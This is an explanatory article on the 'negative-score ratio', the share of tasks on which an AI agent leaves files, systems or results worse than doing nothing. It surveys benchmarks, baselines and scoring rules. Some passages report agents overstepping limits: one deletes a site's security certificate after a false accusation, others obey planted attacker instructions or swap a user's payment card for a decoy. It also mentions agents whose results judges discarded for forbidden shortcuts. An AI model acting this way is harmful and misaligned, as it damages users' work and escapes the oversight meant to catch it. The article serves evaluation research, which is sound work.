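# How often AI agents leave things worse than doing nothing: the negative-score ratio and how to lower it

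## What it means for an agent to do worse than nothing

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files or a web page, takes an action, looks at the result and acts again until it stops. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can change the user's files, so it sometimes leaves the user worse off than if it had never started. The negative-score ratio is the share of tasks on which an agent's result is worse than a stated baseline, usually the outcome if the agent had done nothing.

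The definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* are typical of those used by people who test agents. A task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. Testers often make several runs because a language model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the code, model or person that scores the run. The outcome, which matters most here, is the state in which the run leaves the files or the database, whatever the agent reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An agent is a model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls, so the same model in two different harnesses counts as two agents. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with their graders, and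 an agent's benchmark score is normally its average over the tasks.

### One zero for several results

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can speed up programs that already work. Its 32 jobs come from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. For each job, the agent has eight hours to edit, build and test the program. A separate verifier then rebuilds the submission, checks its output, and compares its running time with that of the original, partly on inputs the agent has never seen.

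The new program may be correct and faster. It may run just as fast as before, because the agent found nothing to change or its changes made no difference. It may be correct but slower. Or it may be broken and fail to build, crash or print wrong numbers.

Liu and colleagues reward the fraction of running time that the agent saves, with a minimum reward of zero. A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, while programs that are unchanged, slower or broken all earn zero. A pass/fail score for whether the program is correct and faster also groups those three results together, and it omits the size of the speedup.

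The floor suits a benchmark meant to compare how much time agents can save, but the laboratory is concerned with what it could lose. If the program comes back unchanged, the laboratory has lost eight hours of computing. A slower program delays every later simulation until somebody notices, and a program that prints wrong numbers without warning could invalidate a published result.

The same thing happens outside programming. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes decline to act, repeats an observation from earlier work on agents that use websites: the usual graders give the same zero to an agent that abstains (ends the task without making the change) as to one that leaks the user's credit card. This scoring also favours guessing. An agent whose instructions lack a required detail uses up turns and may not finish if it pauses to ask, whereas if it guesses,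 it will sometimes be right and score. Because a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining, developers who select agents by such scores will tend to end up with agents that guess.

### The ratio and its name

Telling these zeros apart takes a score that can go below zero. A baseline-relative score is zero when the result equals the baseline, positive when it is better and negative when it is worse. There are several ways to build one, and they disagree about how far below zero a broken program belongs, but for the ratio only the sign matters. If an agent attempts $N$ tasks and $s_i$ is its baseline-relative score on task $i$, then

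$$\text{negative-score ratio} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i < 0}{N}.$$

Suppose an agent works on ten programs. It speeds up five, leaves two unchanged, slows one down and breaks two. Three of the ten end up worse than before, so its negative-score ratio is 30%. A second agent speeds up five programs and leaves the other five unchanged, so its ratio is zero. Both agents get 50% on a pass/fail score.

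A result counts as negative only if it is strictly below the baseline. The denominator is all tasks, including those on which the agent abstained. If an agent makes several runs at each task, writers can instead divide the number of negative runs by the total number of runs, but they should say so because this is a slightly different quantity. The ratio describes what the agent hands over. If the laboratory tests the new program, finds it broken and goes back to the old one, it loses little besides time, but the agent's result was still below the baseline.

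"Negative-score ratio" is a descriptive term, as the quantity has no standard name. The closest phrase in print is the "Negative Reward Ratio" in *FireCommander* (2020), a simulation in which teams of robots fight wildfires. That ratio measures something different, since it divides the total penalty a player collects by an expected penalty and doesn't count tasks.

The idea has appeared before under other names. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a data analysis benchmark, scores each run as positive, zero or negative against a baseline and reports the percentage of runs that score above −5%. The percentage left over is close to a negative-score ratio over runs, except that it leaves out losses smaller than 5%.

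### Worse than what?

The ratio means little until one knows the baseline, and three are in common use.

The do-nothing baseline is the result that would have followed if the agent had taken no action. Comparing the agent's result with this baseline shows whether the user should have run the agent at all. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the baseline as the value that people obtain if nobody deploys an agent. In their account, people still go on working and events take their course. They treat this baseline as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. They criticize much of the existing theory for measuring an agent against the best possible one, since an agent can fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good.

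The starting version is the working code, model, data or configuration that the agent is given to improve. Comparing the agent's result with it shows whether the agent improved it. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison for 30 machine-learning experiments. In each, the agent sees the result of a first training run and then, in the main tests, changes the training settings five times, seeing the new results each time. A score of zero matches the first run, and a negative score means the agent made the result worse. The benchmark scores the result after the final change, not the best one along the way, so an agent that finds an improvement but doesn't keep it can still score below zero.

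For a program that nobody else is working on, the do-nothing baseline is the same as the starting version. The two differ when the situation would have changed by itself. For example, a server's disk is filling up and will bring the server down by morning. An agent deletes old files, which keeps the server running but breaks a weekly report. The server is now in a worse state than when the agent started, but a much better one than if the agent had done nothing. The result may be negative compared with the starting version, but it is positive compared with doing nothing, and a user who wants to know whether the agent was worth having should use the comparison with doing nothing.

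The third baseline is the unaided agent, meaning the same agent without the skill, memory or tool that a developer wants to test. *Skill Issue* (2026) uses this baseline to test skill documents, which are files of advice about a particular codebase that an agent can read before it starts work. An agent can solve many tasks without advice, so scoring only the aided run would credit the document with things the agent could do anyway. *Skill Issue* therefore compares pairs of runs, one with the document and one with an empty document in its place. An empty document compared with itself scores exactly 0.5, so a score below 0.5 means the advice hurt. *ST-Bench* (2026) makes a related comparison between a system of several agents and a single agent on 100 scientific research tasks.

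A negative score against the unaided agent means the advice made the result worse, but the user may still be better off than with no agent at all. For example, advice might turn a large improvement into a small one. The user can also lose when the score is positive. If the unaided agent breaks a program and the aided agent only slows it down, the advice has helped, but the program's owner would have been better off running neither agent.

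### What other studies count

Much of the evidence about agents that do damage comes from studies that use other words for it. A term that recurs in them is regression: something that worked before the agent's change and fails after it. (Anthropic's "regression evals" are a different matter. They check whether a new version of an agent still manages the tasks that earlier versions could do.) Four measures come closest to the negative-score ratio:

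- Regression rate. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, count the tests that an agent's code changes break, as a share of all tests that passed before. They also report the share of patches (sets of code changes) that break at least one test.
- Over-correction rate. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, count the runs in which an agent damages correct work after something in its instructions or files wrongly blames that work for a fault.
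- Harm rate. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, count the runs in which a robot under an agent's control does harm, risks harm or obeys an instruction planted by an attacker.
- The complement of baseline win rate. Huai and colleagues count the tasks on which the agent beats the starting version. What remains is the tasks on which it did worse, plus the ties.

The over-correction rate comes closest. Mao and colleagues start each scored test from a state that has passed every check, then introduce the false accusation. In one case, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent finds that it has no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate will cut off secure connections, but it removes it anyway and the site goes down. To measure the damage, the researchers replay a fixed set of events on the final state. Here the events are 60 connection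 attempts, which all succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it. Because every check passed at the start, a run can't improve on them, and a single failure puts it below its starting point. The over-correction rate is therefore a true negative-score ratio over runs, with the state before the accusation as the baseline. But it covers only tasks in which the right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

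Regression rates are a less direct measure of whether an agent did worse than nothing. They count a patch that repairs a serious bug but breaks one trivial test, even though the owner may be glad to have it. They also miss some harm, such as a change that halves a program's speed, and so puts it below the baseline, while all its tests still pass. Alonso and colleagues leave empty patches out of both their rates, so an agent that more often submits nothing has its failures divided by a smaller number. In their main experiment, on 100 tasks, 26 of the plain agent's 86 patches broke at least one test, compared with 25 of 74 from the same agent with their tool. The agent with the tool therefore looks slightly worse per patch, even though it caused a regression on one fewer task.

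Unlike a pass/fail score, the harm rate distinguishes a harmful run from a safe run that fails to finish. But Zhu and colleagues count potential harm as harm. If a robot carries a knife over a person's hand and sets it down where the user wanted it, they count the run as harmful even if nobody is hurt, while a score based on the final state would put it above doing nothing. Their choice is sensible for robots, because luck should not excuse a dangerous movement, but it means the harm rate does not measure the share of results below a baseline.

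Subtracting a win rate from 100% gives the share of ties and losses combined, so it can overstate the negative-score ratio. Suppose an agent returned the starting settings unchanged on all of Huai and colleagues' tasks. If repeated training gave identical results, its baseline win rate would be 0%, leaving 100% as ties and losses, but its negative-score ratio would be zero. The treatment of ties can be inconsistent even within a single paper. *IDA-Bench* describes a metric for whether an agent "meets or exceeds the baseline", but the accompanying formula counts only scores above zero.

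### Failure, misuse and catastrophe

Only some failures score below the do-nothing baseline. An agent that cannot book a flight and says so has failed, but it scores about zero. An agent that books the wrong flight on a nonrefundable ticket has also spent the user's money, so only the second failure counts in the numerator of the negative-score ratio. An agent can still do harm without changing any files if it takes up time in which somebody else would have solved the problem.

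Misuse is a separate subject. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tests whether agents refuse requests for fraud, cybercrime or harassment, and pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart to catch agents that refuse too much. In the harmful tasks, the user wants the harm, and the concern is that the agent will carry it out well. The negative-score ratio is meant for cases where someone makes a reasonable request and gets back something worse than they had. The two can overlap when an attacker plants a false accusation or hidden instruction that leads the agent to do damage, but then the attacker and the owner of the damaged work are different people.

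Most results below the baseline are far from catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is worse than if nobody had deployed the robot but hardly a catastrophe. They argue that any definition of catastrophe must require a result below the do-nothing baseline and say how far below. They measure that distance by how much the agent undoes of what past human activity or other favourable conditions had provided. The agent need not be malicious, and they compare it to people who fell a rainforest for their own purposes and ruin the lives of its animals as a by-product. The negative-score ratio counts a broken vase and a catastrophe as one task each, which is a good reason to report it with some measure of the size of the losses.

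The three remaining practical questions are how to measure the ratio when runs are noisy and someone must choose the zero point, how large the ratio is for current agents, and what lowers it. Under a do-nothing baseline, an agent that never acts has a ratio of zero, so a method that lowers the ratio may have prevented harm or only made the agent act less.

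## How the zero point and the score are set

A baseline-relative score begins with the choice of a baseline. Marklund and colleagues give the do-nothing baseline an exact definition. They describe the world as a series of states, with a reward function $r$ that measures how good each state is for the people concerned. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The baseline value is

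$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r\!\left(S^{\emptyset}_{t+1}\right)\right],$$

where $S^{\emptyset}_1, S^{\emptyset}_2, \ldots$ are the states the world passes through if nobody deploys the agent. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything the designer doesn't know, including how the world would develop and exactly what people want from it.

This baseline value separates benefit from detriment because an owner whose agent delivers less than it would have done better not to deploy the agent. If zero were instead the worst possible value, which a capable and malicious agent would achieve, an agent could score far above zero and still ruin things. Mnih and colleagues, in their 2015 work on video games, set zero at the score of a player who presses buttons at random. Marklund and colleagues object that random actions change almost nothing in some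 environments and could wreck others, so a zero set this way means different things on different tasks.

Their definition averages over all possible outcomes because it is meant for judging a whole agent design before anyone deploys it. To calculate the negative-score ratio, a tester makes the same comparison for each task separately.

### The state at the start and the state without the agent

The baseline value can be far from the value of the state in which the agent starts. Marklund and colleagues calculate both for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with a marker that people have already moved close to a square they like. If nobody deploys an agent, people keep moving the marker towards that square in four steps out of five, and the baseline value is about 7.8. People would get about 4.1 of this if the marker stayed at its starting position forever, and the other 3.7 or so comes from the later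 improvement. An agent that froze the marker at its starting position would do no damage compared with the start, but it would leave people about 3.7 below the baseline.

The gap can be positive or negative. In an invented example, an outage has left a website answering 60% of requests when an agent takes over the repair.

| | At the start | Later, without the agent | Later, with the agent | Compared with the start | Compared with doing nothing |
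|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage that worsens | 60% | 20% | 50% | −10 points | +30 points |
| Outage that heals | 60% | 99% | 80% | +20 points | −19 points |

If a tester uses the state of the system at the start as the baseline, an agent can be blamed for an outage that was worsening anyway, or credited with a recovery that it held back. In the first case, a program is using up the server's memory, and the agent slows the decline without stopping it. In the second, a network supplier is at fault and fixes the problem within the hour, but the agent has meanwhile moved the traffic to weaker backup servers and left it there.

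The score also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an agent restores the site at noon, and the outage would have ended on its own at three. By evening the site is in the same state either way, so comparing final states gives a score of zero, even though customers gained three hours of service. The baseline value accounts for those hours because it adds up rewards over the whole history.

A practical drawback of the do-nothing baseline is that it requires finding out what would have happened without the agent. In a simulation, a tester can run a second copy of the environment without the agent. On a live system, the operator has to estimate the outcome, perhaps by leaving a random selection of minor faults alone. The starting state is much easier to record, so it is a reasonable substitute where little would have changed by itself.

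Researchers were comparing agents with their own inaction before agents were built on language models. Marklund and colleagues cite research on side effects by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), Krakovna and colleagues (2018) and Turner and colleagues (2020), who developed ways to discourage agents from making unnecessary changes. These methods typically define a baseline state or history, often the one in which the agent does nothing, and penalise the agent for departing from it. This earlier research uses the baseline to measure how much the agent has changed its surroundings, while Marklund and colleagues use it to judge whether people are better or worse off.

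### From a difference to a score

Subtracting the baseline from the agent's result already gives the sign, which is all that the ratio needs. But a tester who also wants to average over tasks can't add seconds of running time to percentage points of accuracy. The usual remedy is to divide by the distance between the baseline and some better result, called the reference:

$$s = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}.$$

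The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. The formula also works for quantities where lower is better, such as running time or error, because the numerator and denominator then both change sign.

The size of a loss depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent returns a version with 0.75. The reference could be a good published result, a result barely better than the starting version, or a perfect score.

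| Reference accuracy | Score | Clipped to the range −1 to 1 | Floored at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The agent lost five points of accuracy in every row, but its score is ten times as large in the first row as in the last because the known room for improvement is much smaller there. If the agent scores 1 on a second task by matching the reference, its mean over the two tasks is −0.75 when the first task's reference is 0.82 and 0.25 when it is 0.90. The negative-score ratio is 50% in both cases because one of the two scores is negative.

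Clipping replaces any score below −1 with −1 and any score above 1 with 1. This stops one task with a small denominator from dominating the mean. It also keeps the sign of every score, so the ratio doesn't change. A floor at zero replaces every negative score with zero, which makes the ratio zero for every agent, and nobody can recover the true ratio from the floored scores.

The formula fails if the reference is not better than the baseline. If the reference in the example were 0.79, the agent's loss of 0.05 would become a score of +5, because both differences are negative. This can easily happen when a tester takes references from old publications and the starting version is already well tuned. Testers can avoid the error by taking the sign from the plain difference between the agent's result and the baseline, and using the normalised score only for its size.

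Gains and losses may also need different references. Liu and colleagues reward faster programs using the formula above with a running time of zero as the reference, so no program can reach a reward of 1. Without their floor, a program that takes three times as long as the original would score −2, and scores would have no lower limit.

Marklund and colleagues measure losses against a reference below the baseline, the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a history unrelated to anything people want. In their toy world it is zero, so an agent that lowers the value from 7.8 to 3.9 removes half of the value people stood to have. They call this result 0.5-catastrophic.

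### Rules that hide losses and rules that create them

Published benchmarks differ in where they set zero and how they score broken or missing results. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has agents build models for 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating which patients will die in hospital. It sets zero at the score of "null predictions", which contain no information about the individual patient, and uses a perfect score as the reference. It then limits every normalised score to the range 0 to 1. Most of the tasks measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A model that scores 0.45 does worse than guessing, but after normalisation it gets the same zero as the null predictions. A missing or unreadable submission also gets zero in the version of the scores that penalises invalid runs.

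The floor matters most on the three tasks about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their measure rewards timely alarms and subtracts points for false and missed ones, so a model that raises enough false alarms would score below zero without the floor. On the main sepsis task, an agent called AI Scientist v2 made two valid runs with a mean score of 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.256, which implies that one run scored about 0.36 and the other about zero. Because of the floor, the second score could mean either that the model did nothing useful or that it raised so many false alarms that a ward would be better off without it.

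The results of Zhou and colleagues also show that the negative-score ratio depends heavily on where the zero is set. They trained a simple prediction model with fixed settings for each task, and a hospital that already used such a model would want it as the baseline. Averaged over three runs, an agent called AIDE scores below the simple model on 6 of the 15 tasks, a ratio over tasks of 40%, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does so on 1, a ratio of 7%. With null predictions as the zero, neither agent has a negative average on any task.

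Besides their reward, Liu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the speedups, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ speedups. They enter 1× for every program that is incorrect or no faster than the original, so slowdowns don't lower the mean. For example, a program that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast average 1.41×, when an ordinary geometric mean would give 1×. The omitted slowdowns can be large. When Liu and colleagues replayed one molecular simulation program with its source code unchanged, its speed ranged from 0.29× to 2.12× depending only on the build and runtime settings. At 0.29×, the program takes more than three times as long as the original, but it would be entered as 1×.

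A benchmark can also fill in answers that an agent fails to deliver. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) give an agent millions of items to label and a budget far too small to run a large language model on each one, so the agent has to build another labeling method, such as a small model or a set of rules. If answers are missing when the budget runs out, the benchmark inserts uninformative ones (an empty string, a random label or a confidence of 0.5, depending on the task). The zero point is the score of a file made up entirely of such answers, so an agent that delivers nothing scores about zero, as it should against a do-nothing baseline.

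An agent that delivers millions of useless labels also scores about zero. This is too lenient, because a shop may act on random labels but would know if it had none. On the task of detecting machine-written text, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 0.500 at a reported cost of nearly $12 a run. The inserted answers get exactly the same score, so we can't tell from the average whether the agent submitted nothing or submitted worthless answers.

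*NatureBench* (2026) has the opposite problem, because its scores can be negative when nobody is worse off. Its 90 scientific prediction tasks come from papers in Nature journals, and zero is the best result published in the source paper. The score is the agent's relative distance from that result, averaged over the task's test sets. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 12 agents, equals or beats the published result on 47.8% of the tasks, so arithmetically its negative-score ratio is 52.2%. But the agent starts from the data without the published method, and a model that comes close to the published result may be very valuable to a laboratory that had none. The ratio here measures how often agents fall short of the best, a comparison that Marklund and colleagues warn against using to judge harm.

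An agent with no valid submission on a task scores −1 for it. This rule adds to the count of negative scores. GPT-5.5 scores below zero on 50 tasks, and on 14 of those it had no valid result, in 13 cases because a judge threw the result out for forbidden shortcuts. The rule can also raise the mean, because scores on error measures have no lower limit. A submission with five times the published error scores −4, which is worse than submitting nothing. GPT-5.5's mean is −3.14 over its valid results and −2.81 once the missing ones count as −1. Ranking agents by the second mean would reward some of them for failing to submit a valid result.

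### Running an agent that does nothing

A tester can find a benchmark's zero point by running a null agent, a program that takes no action, through the benchmark. The null agent should score zero on every task if the scores measure improvement over doing nothing, and close to zero overall if they measure ability.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a null agent on τ-bench, which tests agents that handle customers' requests. The null agent returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had passed 35%.

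The null agent passes some tasks because they are deliberately impossible. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), a talk by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is nonrefundable and refuses. An agent that returns immediately without looking anything up also passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues regard this as a flaw, and it is one in a test of ability, since the null agent passes without applying any airline rules. But the null agent's passes are useful for the negative-score ratio because they identify the tasks where doing nothing was right. An agent that fails one of those tasks has done worse than nothing by the benchmark's standard. On the remaining 62%, where the null agent fails, a pass/fail score can only show that an agent matched the null agent or beat it.

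Based on the two published totals, the GPT-4o agent's negative-score ratio, the share of tasks where it did worse than nothing, could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. It is 3% if the null agent also passed every task that the GPT-4o agent passed, and 38% if the null agent passed none of them. To show the actual ratio, a benchmark needs to publish the null agent's result for each task alongside the real agent's.

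A small change in a scoring rule can create the same effect. One task in *Agent in a Bottle* is to extract facts from 4.77 million product listings. In about 1.78 million cases, the listing doesn't contain the fact, and the correct answer is a special "no value" marker. Sonthalia and colleagues fill in missing answers with an empty string. If they had used the marker instead, an agent that delivered nothing would have been right on 37% of the items.

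In the same test, unchanged programs did not always measure at exactly 1×. Liu and colleagues ran each of the 32 original programs through their verifier once, and the measured speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. If every speedup below 1× counted as a loss, an agent that changed nothing would have a negative-score ratio of about 50%. Scores of this kind therefore need a margin within which a result counts as a tie, and its width depends on how much the measurements vary between runs.

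### Damage that the scorer does not look for

Even when the zero point is right, a score covers only what the scorer checks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast routines for graphics processors, overstates the share of correct routines by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs miss too many cases. For benchmarks that inspect the final state of a database or file system, their checklist includes checking the parts that are irrelevant to the task as well as the relevant ones. Otherwise, an agent that books the right flight but deletes another customer's reservation can pass.

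In *Auto-MD-bench*, the sign of the agent's score depends on how the tester expects the predictions to be used. The main score on most tasks depends only on how a model ranks patients, and Codex beats the simple models on the average of the main scores. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the predicted risks were accurate, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. The average error was 0.086 for Codex and 0.027 for the simple models. A hospital that only ranks its patients would therefore gain from the agent's work, but one that treats everybody above a fixed risk could well lose.

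*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measures how much harm a scorer overlooks. The researchers used a language model as the judge and varied only the evidence it received, keeping its definition of harm and its reasoning effort the same. One version, the action judge, read the agent's instructions, tool calls and final message. The other, the state judge, saw none of these but could search the files or websites that the agent left behind. In two of the three environments, the researchers got an agent to do harm in various ways, such as stealing files or altering stored payment details, and confirmed each harm with a separate check. The third environment, OS-Harm, contains 150 recorded runs that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless.

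| Environment | Confirmed harms | Found by the action judge | Found by the state judge | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 |

In the first two environments, the action judge found 53% of the harms, the state judge found 91%, and the two together found 94%. Almost all of the gain over the action judge alone came from looking at the final state. In one run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. Its action record showed only that it had written a card, and the substitution was visible only in the stored data.

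These percentages probably make the state judge look better than it is. The researchers chose harms that change files or stored data, and they counted only runs on which both judges gave a verdict, which left out the 26 of 75 browser runs where the state judge gave none. On OS-Harm, where people had labelled the runs from the record of actions, the state judge did slightly worse than the action judge because it missed cases in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing. Many of the harms came from deliberately harmful instructions, so the figures may not apply to accidents during ordinary work.

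The state judge missed a deletion because it had no record of the earlier state, so a deleted file looked the same as one that had never existed. It also missed a keylogger that had not yet taken effect at the time of the check. A scorer therefore needs a copy of the state before the run as its baseline, and it may need to check the state again later.

On OS-Harm, a single judge with both the record and the search tools found 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges found 77%. With an account of the events already in front of it, the single judge did less checking of its own, making about 13 tool calls per run compared with the state judge's 24.

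The two judges together find more harms than the action judge alone, but they also raise more false alarms. On the 86 harmless runs in OS-Harm, the action judge raised 6 and the two together raised 15. False alarms inflate the ratio a great deal when harm is rare. If 10 runs in every 100 do real harm, then at the rates Setia and colleagues found on OS-Harm, the action judge would flag about 7 of the harmful runs and 6 of the harmless ones, a ratio of 13%. The two judges together would flag about 8 of the harmful runs and 16 of the harmless ones, a ratio of 23%. The pair therefore gives a much worse estimate of how common harm is, unless a person checks the runs it flags.

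## What the ratio shows that the mean score does not

The mean score combines what an agent gains on some tasks with what it loses on others. Suppose an agent improves a share $p$ of its tasks by an average of $G$, makes a share $q$ worse by an average of $L$, and scores zero on the rest. Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of tasks gives

$$\text{mean score} = pG - qL.$$

Here $q$ is the negative-score ratio and $L$ is the average loss, written as a positive number. Agents with very different values of $q$ can have the same mean score, as in this example with ten tasks.

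| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +0.3 on all ten | +0.9 on five, −0.3 on five |
| Share improved × average gain | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Negative-score ratio × average loss | 0 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Negative-score ratio | 0% | 50% |

Which agent is better depends on whether the owner can reject bad results. A laboratory that tests every new program, and keeps the old one if the new one is worse, averages 0.45 with agent B and 0.30 with agent A. But if the results take effect unchecked and each program belongs to a different customer, agent B leaves five customers worse off and agent A leaves none.

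The 0.45 is also the mean score agent B would have had if it had done nothing on the five tasks it made worse. Doing nothing on every such task always raises an agent's mean by $qL$, where $q$ is the negative-score ratio and $L$ is the average loss on those tasks. Agent A's mean would stay the same because it has no negative scores.

Real agents can't perfectly predict which tasks they will spoil, so they will also abstain on some that they would have improved. If an agent abstains on a share $r$ of its bad tasks and a share $f$ of its good ones, and the skipped tasks have the average loss or gain for their kind, its mean changes by $r \times qL - f \times pG$. For agent B this is $0.15r - 0.45f$, so abstaining raises the mean only if $r$ is more than three times $f$. If agent B abstains on four of its five bad tasks and one good task, its mean rises to 0.33, but if it abstains on two good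 tasks, its mean falls to 0.24. The ratio is 10% in both cases, so the ratio alone can't show whether abstaining raised or lowered the mean.

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 95 simulated customer projects, such as repairing the system that a drilling company uses to claim money back from a contractor. Leaving the customer's system unchanged scores 0, and an expert's solution scores 1. Mistral Small 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal mean scores (−0.32 and −0.33), but Mistral scored below zero on 57 projects (60%) and Haiku on 79 (83%).

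For Mistral's mean to be that low, its 57 negative scores must average at least 0.53 below zero. On 23 tasks, the system Mistral delivered did more harm than the expert's solution did good. Some of Haiku's negative scores may be much closer to zero, because the benchmark deducts a charge for questions to the customer's staff, so an agent that asks a question and then changes nothing scores slightly below zero.

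Across the 13 agents that Yang and colleagues tested, the ratio mostly falls as the mean rises. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest mean, 0.56, and the fewest tasks below zero, 5. The three agents with means near 0.2 have 26 to 28 tasks below zero. The ratio is therefore most informative when agents have similar means, or when the owner cares more about avoiding losses than about the total gain.

### How much damage a good mean allows

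Suppose that scores lie between −1 and 1 and that an agent has a positive mean $m$. If it makes a share $q$ of its tasks worse, at most $1-q$ of them can have positive scores, and each of those adds at most 1 to the total. The gains therefore contribute at most $1-q$ to the mean. The losses then subtract something, so $m < 1-q$, which means that

$$q < 1-m.$$

An agent with a mean score of $m$ can have a ratio of zero, if it scores exactly $m$ on every task, or a ratio as close to $1-m$ as the number of tasks permits. For example, an agent that scores +0.99 on 31 tasks and −0.01 on 69 has a mean of 0.30, but its ratio is 69% because it made 69 of the 100 tasks worse.

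The losses in that example are tiny, and larger ones would leave less room. If the average loss is $L$, the same argument gives

$$q \le \frac{1-m}{1+L}.$$

If the mean is 0.30 and the average loss is 0.3, the ratio can be at most 54%, so agent B's 50% is close to the limit. If the average loss is 1, the limit is 35%. An agent could therefore do the greatest possible damage on 35 tasks in 100, score a perfect 1 on the other 65, and still average 0.30.

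All of this depends on gains having an upper limit. If a score has no upper limit, one large enough gain can offset losses on every other task, so the ratio can approach 100% at any mean.

Statisticians have the same problem when they test treatments on people. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) compares the average effect of a treatment with the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people who do worse with it than without it. Suppose each person's outcome is either good or bad, both with the treatment and without it, and all four combinations are equally common. The treatment's average effect is then zero, even though it harms a quarter of the people and helps another quarter.

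In a trial, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so Kallus can usually calculate only a range for the fraction harmed. People who test agents can often measure both outcomes.

### Success rate, variance and repeated runs

Three other common measures can look like substitutes for the ratio. The success rate is the share of runs that pass. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, as the average squared distance from their mean. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent passes a task in all of $k$ runs, unlike pass@k, which is the chance that it passes in at least one.

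Each of these can change while the others and the ratio stay the same. In the invented example below, five agents each attempt five tasks twice, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.5. The ratio here is the share of runs that score below zero.

| Agent | Scores | Success rate | Variance | pass^2 | Negative-score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.1 on every task | 50% | 0.16 | 0% | 0% |
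| Fewer successes | 1 and 0 on two tasks, 0 and 0 on three | **20%** | 0.16 | 0% | 0% |
| Less spread | 0.6 and 0.4 on every task | 50% | **0.01** | 0% | 0% |
| More repeatable | 0.9 twice on two tasks, 0.1 twice on two, 0.9 and 0.1 on one | 50% | 0.16 | **40%** | 0% |
| More harm | 0.7 and −0.1 on every task | 50% | 0.16 | 0% | **50%** |

The last agent scores 0.2 lower than the original on every run. Its pass rate and the spread of its scores stay the same, so only the ratio shows that half of its runs now do harm.

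Partial credit doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 that adds up the weights of the subtasks an agent completes. An agent that completes eight of ten subtasks and deletes a database on the way gets the same score as one that completes the same eight and leaves everything else alone, unless keeping the database is one of the subtasks.

### Where severity enters the Princeton framework

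The most detailed attempt to separate these properties comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that accuracy treats a harmless formatting error like a deleted file. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

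- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness covers how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are.

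None of the consistency measures can stand in for the negative-score ratio. For example, outcome consistency on a task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that breaks the same program in all five runs therefore has perfect outcome consistency. (According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so its consistency figures are too low.)

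Severity enters only under safety. A language model checks each run against rules such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the correct amount. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and the worst violation sets the severity of the run. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where the second factor is the average severity of the runs with violations.

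The product has the same form as $qL$, a frequency multiplied by an average size, but it counts different events. An agent that pays a correct refund without checking the customer's identity breaks a rule even though the database ends up as it should, while an agent that slows down a program may break no rule.

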